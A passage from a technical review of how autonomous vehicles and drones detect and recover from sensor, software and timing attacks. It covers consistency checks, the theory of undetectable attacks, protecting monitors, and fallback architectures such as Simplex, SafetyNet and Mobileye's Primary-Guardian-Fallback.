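The forest flagged about 39,300 of the 43,975 attacked samples. Its precision of 0.801 implies that it also flagged about 9,800 of the 45,001 normal samples, or 22 per cent. At ten samples a second, that would be about two false alarms per second of normal driving, so the detector would have to combine its results over time before it could sensibly trigger a fallback. Another classifier, naive Bayes, caught 92.3 per cent of attacked samples, but by the same arithmetic it flagged about 40 per cent of normal ones.

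Tsai and colleagues report much better results in their discussion of the alarm threshold. The forest gives each sample a score from 0 to 1, and they report that a threshold between 0.4 and 0.5 flagged 3.98 per cent of normal samples and missed no attacks. But such classifiers usually use a threshold of 0.5, and in the main results the forest missed about one attacked sample in ten.

The two results probably come from different data. The threshold table covers 17,795 samples, exactly the size of one test set, but 13,902 of them are attacked and only 3,893 are normal. The researchers say every test set kept the dataset's overall balance, which would mean about 9,000 normal and 8,800 attacked samples. The table may describe an unusually easy part of the data, or samples used to train the forest. The main results are the better guide because they cover the whole dataset.

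Even the main results may overstate performance. Neighbouring samples from one drive are nearly identical, so if the split put some in the training set and others in the test set, the forest was tested partly on near-copies of its training data. The classifiers were also trained on labelled examples of the same attack, so the experiment doesn't test the detection of unfamiliar attacks, which Tsai and colleagues call a key strength of anomaly detection.

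### Tampered perception software

In the other experiment, the researchers altered the detector's settings and files while the QCar drove at 0.5 to 1.75 metres per second. The car compared the files' fingerprint with the trusted copy every 1, 3 or 5 seconds. It detected all five tampering events in each condition.

The delay before detection is more informative than the perfect score, which was to be expected. The fingerprint depends only on the contents of the files, so the car's speed doesn't affect it, and an altered file stays altered until the next check finds it.

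In one run, the tampering began at 25.00 seconds, and the car detected it within 0.030 seconds and restored the trusted files in another 0.002. This is surprisingly fast for a check that runs every few seconds. If tampering happens at a random moment, a check that runs every second takes half a second on average to find it, and has only a 3 per cent chance of finding it within 0.030 seconds. For a check that runs every five seconds, the average delay is 2.5 seconds and the chance is 0.6 per cent.

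Tsai and colleagues don't give the interval between checks for this run. The delay may have been only 0.030 seconds because the tampering, at 25 seconds, coincided with a check. That would happen with an interval of either one or five seconds if the checks ran on whole seconds. The 0.030 seconds would then mainly measure the time taken to calculate and compare a fingerprint. Alternatively, the car may have checked more often in this run. In either case, 0.030 seconds is not the typical delay for the intervals they tested. With checks five seconds apart, a car at 30 mph travels 67 metres between them.

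The researchers also tested whether the car still behaved correctly after they tampered with its software. They did this 10 seconds into a run, with the QCar moving at about 0.33 metres per second. A fallback perception module took over, and the car stopped at a stop sign at 20 seconds. They don't report a matching run without the fallback, so the car might also have stopped with the tampered software in control.

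The researchers accept that continually fingerprinting all of the dozens of software modules in a full-size car may be impractical. They suggest checking only the files that matter for safety, at staggered times or after events such as a restart.

Neither experiment tested the cross-layer coordinator. Each detector monitored one layer and raised its alarm independently. The file check did trigger a switch to the fallback, which is part of the coordinator's job, but nothing compared one layer's output with another's. The experiments therefore don't show whether the design can stop a cascade.

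### Drones and rovers from 2018 to 2024

There is more evidence for cross-layer checks on small drones and rovers. The control-invariant method described earlier, from *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles with Control Invariants* (Usama, 2018), raises an alarm if the differences between the expected and observed states add up to more than a threshold within a set period. On eleven vehicles, it detected attacks on sensors, actuator signals and control parameters, and it used very little computing power.

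An attacker can try to keep the differences below the threshold. Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman (2019), in *Out of Control*, did this in simulation and on a real drone and rover. Their attacks could make a vehicle crash or end up far from its target, and checks based on control models failed to detect them.

SAVIOR, a 2020 system by Quinonez and colleagues, uses more accurate physical models, which leave an attacker less room to act undetected. PID-Piper, from 2021, also responds during an attack, using a machine-learned controller to calculate safe actuator commands.

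*Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues, 2022; presented at a conference in 2024) describes DeLorean, a system that tries to work out which sensors are under attack. When an existing detector, in this case PID-Piper's, raises an alarm, DeLorean traces how errors developed over several time steps and uses a statistical graph to infer which sensors caused them. It then ignores those sensors and estimates the missing values from a record of the vehicle's state before the attack, while continuing to use the healthy sensors.

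The researchers compared DeLorean with PID-Piper and with a recovery method that always ignores every sensor. A simulated mission succeeded if the vehicle finished within 10 metres of its destination without crashing or stalling:

| Types of sensor attacked | PID-Piper | Ignoring every sensor | DeLorean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 2 | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 84% | 100% |
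| 4 | 0% | 82% | 88% |
| 5 | 0% | 82% | 82% |

A flight with a real drone shows why it helps to know which sensors are wrong. The researchers falsified the drone's satellite and accelerometer readings during take-off and landing. The method that ignores every sensor had no height measurement, so it took the drone to 18 metres instead of 10. It later landed the drone 15 metres from its destination. In a similar flight, DeLorean kept the drone within 1.5 metres of its planned path during take-off and landed it at the destination.

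Dash and colleagues also adapted SAVIOR and PID-Piper to identify the attacked sensors. SAVIOR was right in 60 per cent of cases and PID-Piper in 56 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for DeLorean. Neither SAVIOR nor PID-Piper was designed for this task, and these figures are not detection rates.

To measure false alarms, the researchers flew 20 simulated missions per system in a 15 km/h wind with no attack. SAVIOR raised false alarms in four missions and PID-Piper in three, while DeLorean wrongly flagged a sensor in one. With so few missions, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one between SAVIOR and DeLorean about one time in three, even if the two were equally prone to false alarms.

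Three real drones and a real rover running DeLorean completed 92.5 per cent of missions on average and never crashed. DeLorean wrongly flagged a sensor in 2 to 6 per cent of cases. The researchers lacked the equipment to interfere with the sensors physically, so they partly simulated the attacks by adding errors to the readings in software.

The researchers also simulated three stealthier attacks, which added random, slowly growing or intermittent errors. The growing error went undetected for 15 seconds and moved the drone 3.28 metres off its path. DeLorean then recovered, so the test counts as a success. That is probably reasonable for a delivery drone over an open field, but a car that drifted 3.28 metres sideways would be almost a full lane out of position. The 10-metre limit for a successful mission is nearly three lanes wide, and the researchers assumed there were no obstacles in the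 vehicle's path.

*SpecGuard* (Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2024) applies a stricter test of success than preventing a crash, because earlier recovery methods could do that and still leave the vehicle in danger. In one of the paper's experiments, an earlier method let a drone sink to 15 metres after an attack on its gyroscope, although the mission set a minimum of 25. SpecGuard's recovery controller learns by trial and error in simulation, and its reward depends on how well it respects limits such as minimum altitude, permitted area and distance from obstacles.

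SpecGuard recovered the vehicle from attack in 92.1 per cent of cases and kept it within all its limits in 87.5 per cent. If both figures cover the same runs, the vehicle recovered but broke a limit in at least 4.6 per cent of cases. On real vehicles, both rates were about 90 per cent. The researchers assumed an attacker who knew the vehicle's hardware and software but could attack only one sensor at a time.

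The checks have needed more processor time as they have gained these abilities. Dash and colleagues report that PID-Piper used 6.35 per cent of processor time and DeLorean between 5.5 and 9.2 per cent, depending on the vehicle. SpecGuard added as much as 15.33 per cent on real vehicles. These percentages come from small autopilots, so they don't transfer directly to a car's much larger computer.

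### Cars, sensor timing and radio messages

Studies from 2025 and 2026 apply consistency checks to cars and to earlier parts of the chain. Aslam and colleagues tested their Connected Dependability Cage on a full-size Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park, using two staged scenes.

In one scene, a box with a picture of a car attached to it stood in the Volkswagen's path. The camera network labelled the box a truck, while the LiDAR network found no vehicle. When the box entered the car's safety zone, the monitor detected the disagreement and the car made an emergency stop. The zone's size depends on the car's speed, steering and braking distance, and the design requires a majority of networks to confirm each object in it. The test used only two networks, so no majority could settle a disagreement. Stopping was reasonable, since the box was a real obstacle.

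In the other scene, a person lay on the ground in front of the car. A separate monitor, which looks for scenes unlike the training data, flagged the unusual posture and stopped the car. The researchers then retrained the system on the recorded scene and repeated the test, and the monitor raised no alarm. This shows that the retraining worked for a scene the system had already seen, but not that the system would recognise people in other unusual positions. Once the monitor accepts such a scene as normal, the car depends on its ordinary software to brake for the person.

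Aslam and colleagues tested each monitor separately and present the results as a qualitative first evaluation. They have not yet tested the switch to the simpler backup detector.

Another system, Aion, checks whether camera and LiDAR data come from the same moment. Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues developed it after studying attacks that delay one sensor's data but give it a current timestamp (*On the Fragility of Multimodal Perception to Temporal Misalignment in Autonomous Driving*, 2025). In a driving simulation, outdated LiDAR data caused a car to fail to detect an oncoming truck and hit it head-on. Because the timestamps may be false, Aion compares the content of the data instead.

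A neural network turns each camera frame and each LiDAR scan into a list of numbers. Training makes these lists similar for data recorded at the same moment and different otherwise. Aion compares every recent frame with every recent scan and finds the sequence of pairings with the highest total similarity.

Suppose Aion keeps three frames and three scans, and a true match scores 1 while any other pair scores 0. With correct timing, the total is 3. If the LiDAR is one frame late, only two matches remain, so the total falls to 2. The anomaly score is how far the total falls below 3, in this case 1.

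Aion achieved an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.98 on recordings from two public driving datasets. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked sample gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. A detector with a high AUROC can still raise frequent false alarms. If the scores of normal and attacked samples formed two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 would catch only about half of the attacked samples when set to flag 1 per cent of normal ones. At ten samples a second, it would raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average.

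Shahriar and colleagues also tested a simpler detector based on the same comparison. For constant delays, its AUROC was 0.97 on one dataset and 0.99 on the other. For delays that changed randomly from frame to frame, it fell to 0.92 and 0.88, because some frames still lined up by chance. They warn that such detectors may fail in unfamiliar driving conditions or against attackers who adapt.

*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), from Virginia Tech, includes Aion in a framework it calls cross-layer. The framework divides a vehicle into a body that senses and moves, a brain that perceives and decides, and an interface that includes the clocks and connecting software. It assigns each defence to one part, and Aion to the interface. "Cross-layer" here means that the defences together cover several layers, not that each one compares layers.

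A digital signature can show that a message came from another registered vehicle, but not that its contents are true. Medam (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles*, proposes comparing each message with the receiving car's LiDAR, radar and camera data. To avoid discarding a genuine emergency warning, the car would pass any message it could not clearly confirm or reject to a roadside unit that also receives reports from other vehicles.

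Checking messages against the car's own sensors could have exposed the stationary vehicle that reported a speed of 46 metres per second in the simulations by Gaber and colleagues. But messages are most useful when they describe something the car cannot see, such as a vehicle braking around a bend, and its sensors cannot check those messages. Medam describes an architecture but hasn't tested it. The nearest tested example is the defence by Zhang, Zhang and Mao described earlier, which checks sensor data shared between cars and caught only about half of the attacks in recordings from real roads.

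### How the tests compare

The tests differ in what they ran on, how they counted false alarms, whether the attacker tried to avoid detection, and how many layers the check compared:

| System | Tested on | False alarms | Attacker | Layers compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCar camera detector | Small real car | About 22% of normal samples | Did not adapt to the check | One |
| QCar file check | Small real car | No rate reported | Did not adapt to the check | One |
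| Control invariants | Eleven drones and rovers | No headline figure | Stealthy attacks later defeated similar checks | Two |
| SAVIOR and PID-Piper, in DeLorean's tests | Simulation | 20% and 15% of windy missions | Did not adapt to the check | Two |
| DeLorean | Simulation and four real vehicles | 5% of windy simulated missions | Three stealthy attacks, in simulation | Two, through PID-Piper's detector |
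| SpecGuard | Simulation and real vehicles | No headline figure | Knew the vehicle, attacked one sensor | Its main task is recovery |
| Connected Dependability Cage | Full-size car in a car park | No rate from two staged scenes | None | One |
| Aion | Recorded drives | "Low", with AUROC of 0.92 to 0.98 | Used constant and random delays | One |
| Medam's message check | Not tested | None | None | Two in the design: communication and perception |

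The false-alarm figures can't be ranked, because some count samples and others count missions. A rate per hour of operation would be more useful. If a drone mission lasts about two minutes, a false alarm in 5 per cent of missions means one roughly every 40 minutes. The researchers chose windy conditions to provoke false alarms, so the rate in calm air should be lower, but a car that braked sharply every 40 minutes for no reason would endanger the traffic behind it.

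Tests on real vehicles can be less realistic in other ways. DeLorean was tested on real drones, but the attacks were carried out only in software. The laser attack on the QCar was physical, but the researchers evaluated the detector on recorded data and did not connect it to the car's brakes. The Volkswagen test used a full-size car and brought it to a stop, but it did not include an attacker.

The strongest evidence on attackers who try to avoid detection comes from the drone and rover studies, and it is mixed. *Out of Control* showed that stealthy attacks could defeat checks based on control models. DeLorean recovered from three such attacks, but those followed fixed patterns. An attacker might do more harm by searching for the most damaging error the detector would still accept, as Shen and colleagues did with satellite positions.

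In these tests, every check that compared two layers covered the part of the chain between the vehicle's commands and its measured motion. Such checks can detect false satellite positions or a disturbed gyroscope, which matter to cars as well as drones. But Dash and colleagues exclude sophisticated attacks on LiDAR and radar, and false images projected at cameras, because they regard these as attacks on cars rather than on the drones and rovers they study. None of the tests compared the objects a car detects with the tracks, forecasts and plans it builds from them, although most of the cascades in cars described earlier pass through those layers.

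## What can consistency checks not detect?

A consistency check tests only whether sources agree, so it passes when two sources report the same wrong position. Better thresholds can't remove this limit. For simple systems, control theorists have worked out how many sensors with false readings a system can tolerate and which attacks no check can detect.

### How many false sensors can a system tolerate?

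The theory describes a vehicle by its state *x*, a list of numbers such as position and speed. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, use two equations:

*x*(*t*+1) = *A* *x*(*t*)

*y*(*t*) = *C* *x*(*t*) + *e*(*t*)

The matrix *A* describes how the state changes from one moment to the next, and *C* describes how the sensor readings *y* depend on that state. The attack *e* is zero for every healthy sensor and can take any value for a corrupted one. The set of corrupted sensors is fixed but unknown to the defender, and the model includes no noise.

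A system is observable if its sensor readings over time are enough to work out its state. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (Shoukry and Tabuada, 2013) proves that a defender can recover the state despite any *s* corrupted sensors if and only if the system stays observable after losing any 2*s* sensors.

The factor of two arises because two explanations can fit the same readings. Suppose the system is not observable without some group of 2*s* sensors. Then two different states, P and Q, produce identical readings on all the other sensors. If half of the group gives readings that fit P and the other half gives readings that fit Q, the state could be P with the second half corrupted, or Q with the first half corrupted. Each explanation requires only *s* corrupted sensors, so no calculation can determine which is correct.

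Suppose three sensors each measure a car's position along a road. Any one of them is enough to determine the position, so the system remains observable after losing two, and the theorem therefore allows one corrupted sensor. If the car is at 10 metres and one sensor reports 14, the two readings of 10 outvote it. If two sensors report 14, the vote accepts the wrong position, as in the earlier example with LiDAR, camera and radar. To tolerate two corrupted sensors, the system would have to remain observable after losing four, and it has only three.

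This matches the earlier 2*k* + 1 rule, under which fewer than half of the sources can be faulty, but the theorem also depends on what each sensor measures. Suppose a speed sensor replaces one of the three position sensors. If the two remaining position readings differ by a constant 4 metres, the speed reading fits both. The system still has three sensors, but it can't correct even one false position.

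Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all systems can tolerate any number of corrupted sensors below half, where "almost all" refers to systems whose matrices are filled with arbitrary numbers. The matrices for real vehicles contain many zeros, for example because a speed sensor does not respond to position, so designers can't assume that their system can tolerate that many. Collecting data for more than *n* time steps, where *n* is the number of values in the state, does not increase the number of corrupted sensors a system can tolerate.

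Feedback can sometimes restore the maximum. For example, if a local controller adjusts the car's speed according to its position, the speed readings then carry information about position. But the controller needs uncorrupted measurements of the whole state, so this arrangement suits a system in which an attacker can reach the link to a remote supervisor but not the local controller's wiring.

Calculating the limit for a particular system can also be slow. The straightforward method may need 2ᵖ tests for *p* sensors, or more than a million for 20 sensors. Finding the smallest set of false sensors that would explain the readings is hard in general. Fawzi and colleagues propose a faster method that minimises the total size of the discrepancies instead of the number of suspect sensors. With three position sensors, this method picks the middle reading, as the Airbus computers did for most measurements.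 In other systems, it may tolerate fewer false sensors than the slower method.

When sensors are noisy, the system can recover only a range of possible states. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025), which applies the theory to flight control, keeps every state that agrees with enough of the sensors, within a known noise limit. Suppose three position sensors are accurate to half a metre, at most one gives a false reading, and they report 10.0, 10.4 and 11.2 metres. The true position must lie within half a metre of at least two readings, so it is either between 9.9 and 10.5 metres or between 10.7 and 10.9. A controller can still act safely if it finds an action that is safe for every position in both ranges.

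That guarantee depends on the assumed number of false sensors. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a study of safety monitors in mobile-phone networks, finds that the safety guarantee fails abruptly when the observability condition fails, even where the estimate would lose accuracy gradually.

### Attacks that match normal operation

Detecting an attack is easier than correcting it, because one healthy sensor that disagrees is enough to make a check fail. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) examines attacks that produce no disagreement, and shows that an attack is undetectable if the system's outputs match those of some normal trajectory, possibly from a different starting state. A monitor gives the same result for identical data, so it could detect such an attack only by also raising an alarm on the normal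 trajectory.

Suppose false satellite signals place a car exactly one lane to the left of its true position for a whole trip. The inertial unit doesn't contradict these readings, because a car in the next lane would accelerate and turn in the same way. A camera comparison with the lane markings would catch an offset of 0.9 metres, but it might miss an offset of exactly one lane if the markings of both lanes look alike. Whether an attack can be detected therefore depends on which measurements are checked, and one more healthy sensor may expose an attack that the others miss.

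The faults a monitor can detect also depend on the information it uses. A static monitor compares readings from a single moment. If every position sensor jumps by the same 5 metres between two frames, the readings still agree, so the monitor misses the fault. A dynamic monitor also uses past readings and a model of the vehicle's motion. At ten frames a second, it would calculate that the car had suddenly gained 50 metres per second and reject the jump.

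An active monitor adds a test signal, such as a small steering movement, and looks for the response. This exposes an attacker who replays old sensor recordings, because the recordings don't contain the response. But Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that test signals don't help against the worst possible attack. In a linear system, the effects of the attack and the test signal add up, so an attack that is undetectable without the test signal remains undetectable with it, even if the attacker doesn't know the signal.

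These proofs assume an attacker who knows the system's equations and its exact state at all times and has unlimited computing power. Few real attackers would come close to meeting these assumptions, so the results describe the worst case. But noise helps the attacker, who can hide smaller changes within the ordinary variation of the readings. Any attack that is undetectable without noise is still undetectable with it.

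### How much harm can an undetected attack do?

An attacker who always stays below a check's threshold is never detected, so the detection rate is no use for comparing checks against such an attacker. Urbina and colleagues instead measure how much damage the attacker can do. They assume that the attacker knows the physical model, the test and the threshold, and adapts to every change in them. For each threshold, they calculate the largest deviation an undetected attack can cause per unit of time and compare it with the expected time between false alarms. One detector is better than another if it allows a smaller deviation for the same expected time between false alarms.

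The choice of test affects how much residual can go undetected. A single-sample test with a threshold of 2 allows a residual of 2 in every sample, or a total of 20 over ten samples. The earlier cumulative-sum example, with the same threshold and a bias of 0.5, allows 2.5 in the first sample and 0.5 in each later one, for a total of 7. The two tests would not raise false alarms equally often at the same threshold, which is why the measure includes the time between false alarms.

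Urbina and colleagues compared a single-sample test with a cumulative sum test on a water tank whose controller shut the inlet at a reported level of 0.8 metres. The tank overflowed at 1.1 metres, so a reading 0.3 metres too low could cause a spill. The attacks lasted about 40 minutes on average. The single-sample test prevented a spill only with thresholds so low that false alarms were frequent, while the cumulative sum test prevented one with about 170 minutes between false alarms. That interval is a rough estimate, since eight hours of normal operation would have contained only about three false alarms.

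In the acidity experiment, the attack eventually succeeded against all three physical models, but the most detailed one slowed it down. The attacker needed more than five minutes to make the water acidic enough to damage the equipment against that model, and less than three against the two simpler ones.

By the same measure, the slowly growing error that DeLorean missed for 15 seconds moved the drone 3.28 metres, or about 22 centimetres per second. The researchers did not search for the worst error, so an undetected attacker might be able to do more harm than this.

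Engineers can't stop slow drift by setting the tolerance to zero, because healthy sensors drift too. *SoK: Resilience and Fault Tolerance in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bulusu, 2025) notes that gradual changes in calibration can make a system misinterpret its combined sensor data even when each sensor works correctly.

*A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) proposes changing the detection threshold at random, so that a looser threshold limits false alarms in some periods and a stricter one limits the harm from hidden attacks in others. An attacker could still avoid detection by always staying below the strictest threshold, but would then do less damage.

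*Grounds for Suspicion* (2021) addresses drift more directly. Its method estimates how soon an undetected attack could cause damage and issues a warning when that time becomes too short for operators to respond, which can happen even while every ordinary check is passing. The method was designed for industrial plants and would be harder to use in a car. If a hidden attack could shift the car's position by 20 centimetres a second and the car had 0.9 metres of room, damage could occur in 4.5 seconds. On a narrow road the time would always be about that short, so a system that needed longer to respond would issue the warning constantly.

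The control method also affects how much harm a hidden attack can do. In Urbina and colleagues' simulations of a power grid, a controller that accumulated past errors eventually cancelled the effect of a hidden attack on an actuator. It did not protect against false sensor readings, because it was correcting errors that those readings had created. If an attacker controls every sensor and actuator, the system can move to any state while the residuals stay at zero, so no threshold limits the harm.

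### Shared inputs and false scenes

The theorems depend on the number of corrupted sensors, but in a real vehicle one cause can corrupt several outputs. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) represents perception as a graph that links each sensor to every estimate it contributes to. A designer applying the theorems has to use such a graph to count independent inputs. In the earlier example, LiDAR localisation and the lane comparison shared a stored map, so they count as one input and the satellite position counts as a second. Outputs that all depend on localisation also count as one input.

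The best remedy is a physical reference that does not depend on the suspect input. An active sensor, such as a radar, can provide one by testing whether the signals it receives are echoes of its own transmission. In *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (2016), the sensor changes its transmission at random moments, for example by briefly stopping it. A signal that arrives during the pause must come from another source.

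To stay hidden, an attacker has to notice each change and react in time. Background noise makes this difficult, because reacting faster raises the risk of false alarms. An attacker who accepts only a one-in-a-billion chance of a false alarm has the same chance of detecting a real change within one time step. If the attacker accepts a larger false-alarm probability α, then *K* tests expose the attack with probability at least 1 − (1 − α)ᴷ. For α = 0.001, a thousand tests give at least a 63 per cent chance. This doesn't contradict the result on active monitors, which concerns test signals added to a linear system, whereas silencing the transmitter changes how the sensor measures.

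A consistency check can expose false laser or radar pulses, but it may miss a physical decoy, which returns a genuine echo. If someone puts a life-size dummy of a pedestrian in the road, the camera and LiDAR may agree about it. Both will have measured it correctly, and the error is in interpreting it as a person. Braking for a solid dummy is still reasonable, so a false scene is more dangerous if it hides a hazard or misleads the car about where the road goes.

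In *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022) consider sequences of false images that would make a lane-keeping car steer out of its lane. They point out that an attacker may also have to falsify other sensors to remain undetected. Sensors that work on different physical principles therefore make such an attack harder. These sensors help less when an attacker stages the scene itself, because they all measure the same arrangement of objects.

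### Attacks on the monitor

An attacker who controls the monitor can suppress its alarms or trigger false ones. Some proposed defences assume this cannot happen. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024) presents Hudson, a system that uses a language model to make safe driving decisions when perception is under attack. The threat model assumes that nobody can tamper with Hudson's inputs, internal messages or outputs, and that the car receives several correct frames before an attack begins. These assumptions are reasonable for testing whether the idea works, but other parts of the vehicle would have to protect the monitor.

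The usual reply is to run the monitor on separate, protected hardware and keep it small enough to verify thoroughly. The QCar's file check follows part of this advice by keeping its reference fingerprints in protected storage, but this protection is incomplete if an attacker can alter the program that compares them. Bulusu's survey of defences includes HACMS, a US military research programme that used mathematical proofs to verify drone software.

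Verified code and trusted hardware protect the monitor's calculations but do not ensure that its inputs are true. As Bulusu notes, a monitor that makes software execute only as intended does not prevent anyone from feeding a sensor false signals.

Keeping a monitor small also limits what it can compare. A cross-layer coordinator that checks detected objects, tracks, forecasts and plans needs data from all those layers and code to convert it into comparable forms. Each connection gives an attacker another possible way in. A few simple checks that take measurements directly from the sensors would be easier to protect, but they would miss many tracking and prediction errors.

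### Which results hold for learned perception?

The basic impossibility result carries over to neural networks. If an attack produces the same data as a normal drive, a deterministic monitor will give the same output for both, however the car's perception works. The recovery guarantees are less certain to carry over, because they require the defender to know how each sensor's readings depend on the state.

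Consistency checks are hard to apply to camera images mainly because no simple equation gives an image's pixels from a car's position and speed. The image also depends on the weather, the light and everything else in view. Nonlinearity is a lesser obstacle, because *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) extends the observability condition to nonlinear systems, though it still assumes known equations.

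Khazraei and colleagues represent the image as an unknown function of the state. A neural network estimates part of the state from the image, with an error that varies from place to place. They assume this error stays below a fixed limit only near the conditions in the training data. In unfamiliar conditions, a healthy camera with an unaltered network could be wrong by any amount, and the recovery theorem would have to count it as corrupted even without an attack. Two networks trained on similar data might fail in the same unfamiliar scene, which would use up two of the errors the theorem allows.

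The assumption that the set of corrupted sensors stays fixed is also doubtful for physical attacks on perception. Fawzi and colleagues justify it by arguing that taking control of a sensor is slow compared with estimating the state. But a misleading pattern beside the road might affect a car's front camera, then its side camera, then neither. It would have corrupted two sensors over the whole period, even if only one was wrong at any moment.

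The theorems are also limited because they describe the state as a list of fixed length. They can be used to correct a wrong position for a pedestrian on the list. But if no sensor has detected a pedestrian, the list has no entry to correct.

Khazraei and colleagues look for conditions under which an attacker can push a system into an unsafe state with little chance that any detector, including a learned one, will detect the attack. The attack does more harm if the system would quickly become unstable without control. It is easier to hide if the controller normally brings the system back to its target quickly, because the readings soon settle into the same pattern and become easier to imitate. The attacker must know the system's dynamics and, in some cases, must also have an accurate estimate of its current state. The result shows that a damaging hidden attack can exist, but it does not show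 that someone could generate the necessary images in real time.

Some newer controllers explicitly include perception error in their safety calculations. *GUARDIAN* (2026) relies on an error limit that engineers determine by calibration after training, so the limit is reliable only in conditions that the calibration covered. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) instead treats the error as an unknown function of the true state and adapts when measurements differ from the training data. It must first detect that difference, which is difficult if an attacker has made the measurements look ordinary.

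## What should the system do when a check fails?

A failed check only gives a warning, and some part of the system must keep steering and braking the moving car, often before anyone knows which data is wrong. Most designs therefore keep a fallback driving system ready and switch to it. This works only if the fallback does not share the fault and the car is still in a situation the fallback can handle.

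### A simple module behind a complex one

The usual starting point is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in the 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". It pairs a complex controller built for performance with a simple one built for high assurance. Crenshaw (2008) describes the aim as keeping the safety of the simple controller while gaining the features of the complex one. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois course slides based on Sha's, also describes the logic that checks for safety and switches between the controllers.

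For example, a fast sorting program may contain bugs, but a short separate program can test whether its output is in order and contains the same items as the input. If the output fails the test, or if the fast program takes too long, the computer sorts the original list with a slow method that engineers have proved correct, so the result is always a sorted list.

Driving is harder than sorting a list because a moving car can't wait while the computer tries again. No short test can prove a driving plan correct, either, since the outcome depends on what other people do. A Simplex controller for a moving machine therefore checks whether the simple controller can still recover from the machine's current state, and switches to it before recovery becomes impossible.

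The doer/checker/fallback architecture applies the same idea to self-driving cars. The doer, usually a complex planner, proposes a path. The checker tests the path against safety rules, and the fallback takes over if the path fails. Engineers can then concentrate their most demanding verification on the checker and the fallback.

*SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) describes a system along these lines that was driven in San Francisco. Its doer is a neural network trained on 300 hours of human driving. The checker rejects a path if the car couldn't physically follow it, if it breaks a traffic rule, for example by running a red light, or if it comes too close to the predicted path of another road user. The system then generates simple alternatives in which the car keeps a steady speed, keeps its distance or stops. It discards any that fail the same tests and picks the remaining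 one closest to the network's original path.

The researchers compared the network alone with the complete system in closed-loop simulation:

| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Network alone | With fallback | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
| Passive driving | 213.9 | 277.0 | +29.5% |

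Driving counted as passive when the simulated car was well behind the human driver's recorded position and more than 5 metres per second slower. The fallback added about seven passive events for every ten collisions it prevented. Vitelli and colleagues call this trade-off necessary, and it seems worthwhile, but a slow car can hold up traffic or surprise the driver behind, and the collision count doesn't measure those effects.

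The remaining 4.6 collisions amount to one every 217 miles. This figure includes near misses, because the researchers counted a collision whenever the car came within 5 centimetres of another road user, an obstacle or the edge of the road.

During more than 150 miles of driving on public roads with a safety driver on board, the fallback controlled the car for about 7.9 per cent of the time, or nearly five minutes in every hour. A fallback used this often needs to be tested as a regular part of the driving system.

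SafetyNet protects against mistakes by the planner. It offers much less protection when an earlier layer is compromised, because the planner and the checker both rely on the car's perception and localisation. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the planner may choose a path through that person and the checker will find nothing in the way. The simulations used recorded perception output, so they didn't test this.

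### Voting, and answers that can't be counted

Protection against a bad sensor requires separate channels that use different sensors. The system then needs a rule for combining their answers, and the rule determines which kind of mistake it makes more often. Suppose each of three sensors misses one hazard in 1,000 and wrongly calls for braking on one safe occasion in 1,000, and suppose these errors are independent:

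| Rule for braking | Missed hazards | Unnecessary braking |
|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor is enough | 1 in a billion | 3 in 1,000 |
| At least two must agree | 3 in a million | 3 in a million |
| All three must agree | 3 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion |

Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025* reports the same tripling of unnecessary braking when any one sensor is enough to trigger the brakes. Engineers like majority voting because it avoids both this extreme and the opposite one, in which every sensor must agree.

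However, a majority exists only if the channels choose from the same few answers. Three systems that each draw the course of the lane ahead will draw slightly different curves, so counting identical answers would find no majority. Averaging the answers could be worse. Two safe paths around a parked van can pass on opposite sides, and their average would run into the van.

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology, proposes a method called Primary-Guardian-Fallback for such cases. The Primary produces a path or an estimate of the lane. The Guardian only tests whether the Primary's output is acceptable. If it is, the car uses it. Otherwise, the car uses the output of the Fallback, a second complete driving system.

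For a yes-or-no decision, this gives the same result as a majority vote. Say the camera is the Primary, the radar the Guardian and the LiDAR the Fallback. If the camera and radar agree, the car follows them. If they disagree, the car follows the LiDAR, which will always agree with one of the other two.

Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, state a theorem about how often the method fails. If each part is wrong with probability at most ε and the errors are independent, the combined system is wrong with a probability of order ε². The calculation is short. The system fails if the Primary is wrong and the Guardian accepts it, which has probability ε². It also fails if the Fallback is wrong when the car uses it. That can happen because the Guardian correctly rejected a bad answer or because it wrongly rejected a good one, and each route has probability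 ε²(1 − ε). The total is:

ε² + 2ε²(1 − ε) = 3ε² − 2ε³

This is exactly the failure rate of a two-out-of-three vote among channels of equal quality. When ε is one in 1,000, this rate is about 3 in a million.

The theorem treats each decision separately, so it doesn't cover a Guardian that accepts the Primary in one frame and rejects it in the next. This switching could make the car swerve between two paths that are each safe. The theorem also requires a very reliable Guardian. A module that recognises 999 of every 1,000 bad lane estimates may be nearly as hard to build as one that estimates the lane.

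### BMW's two-out-of-three system

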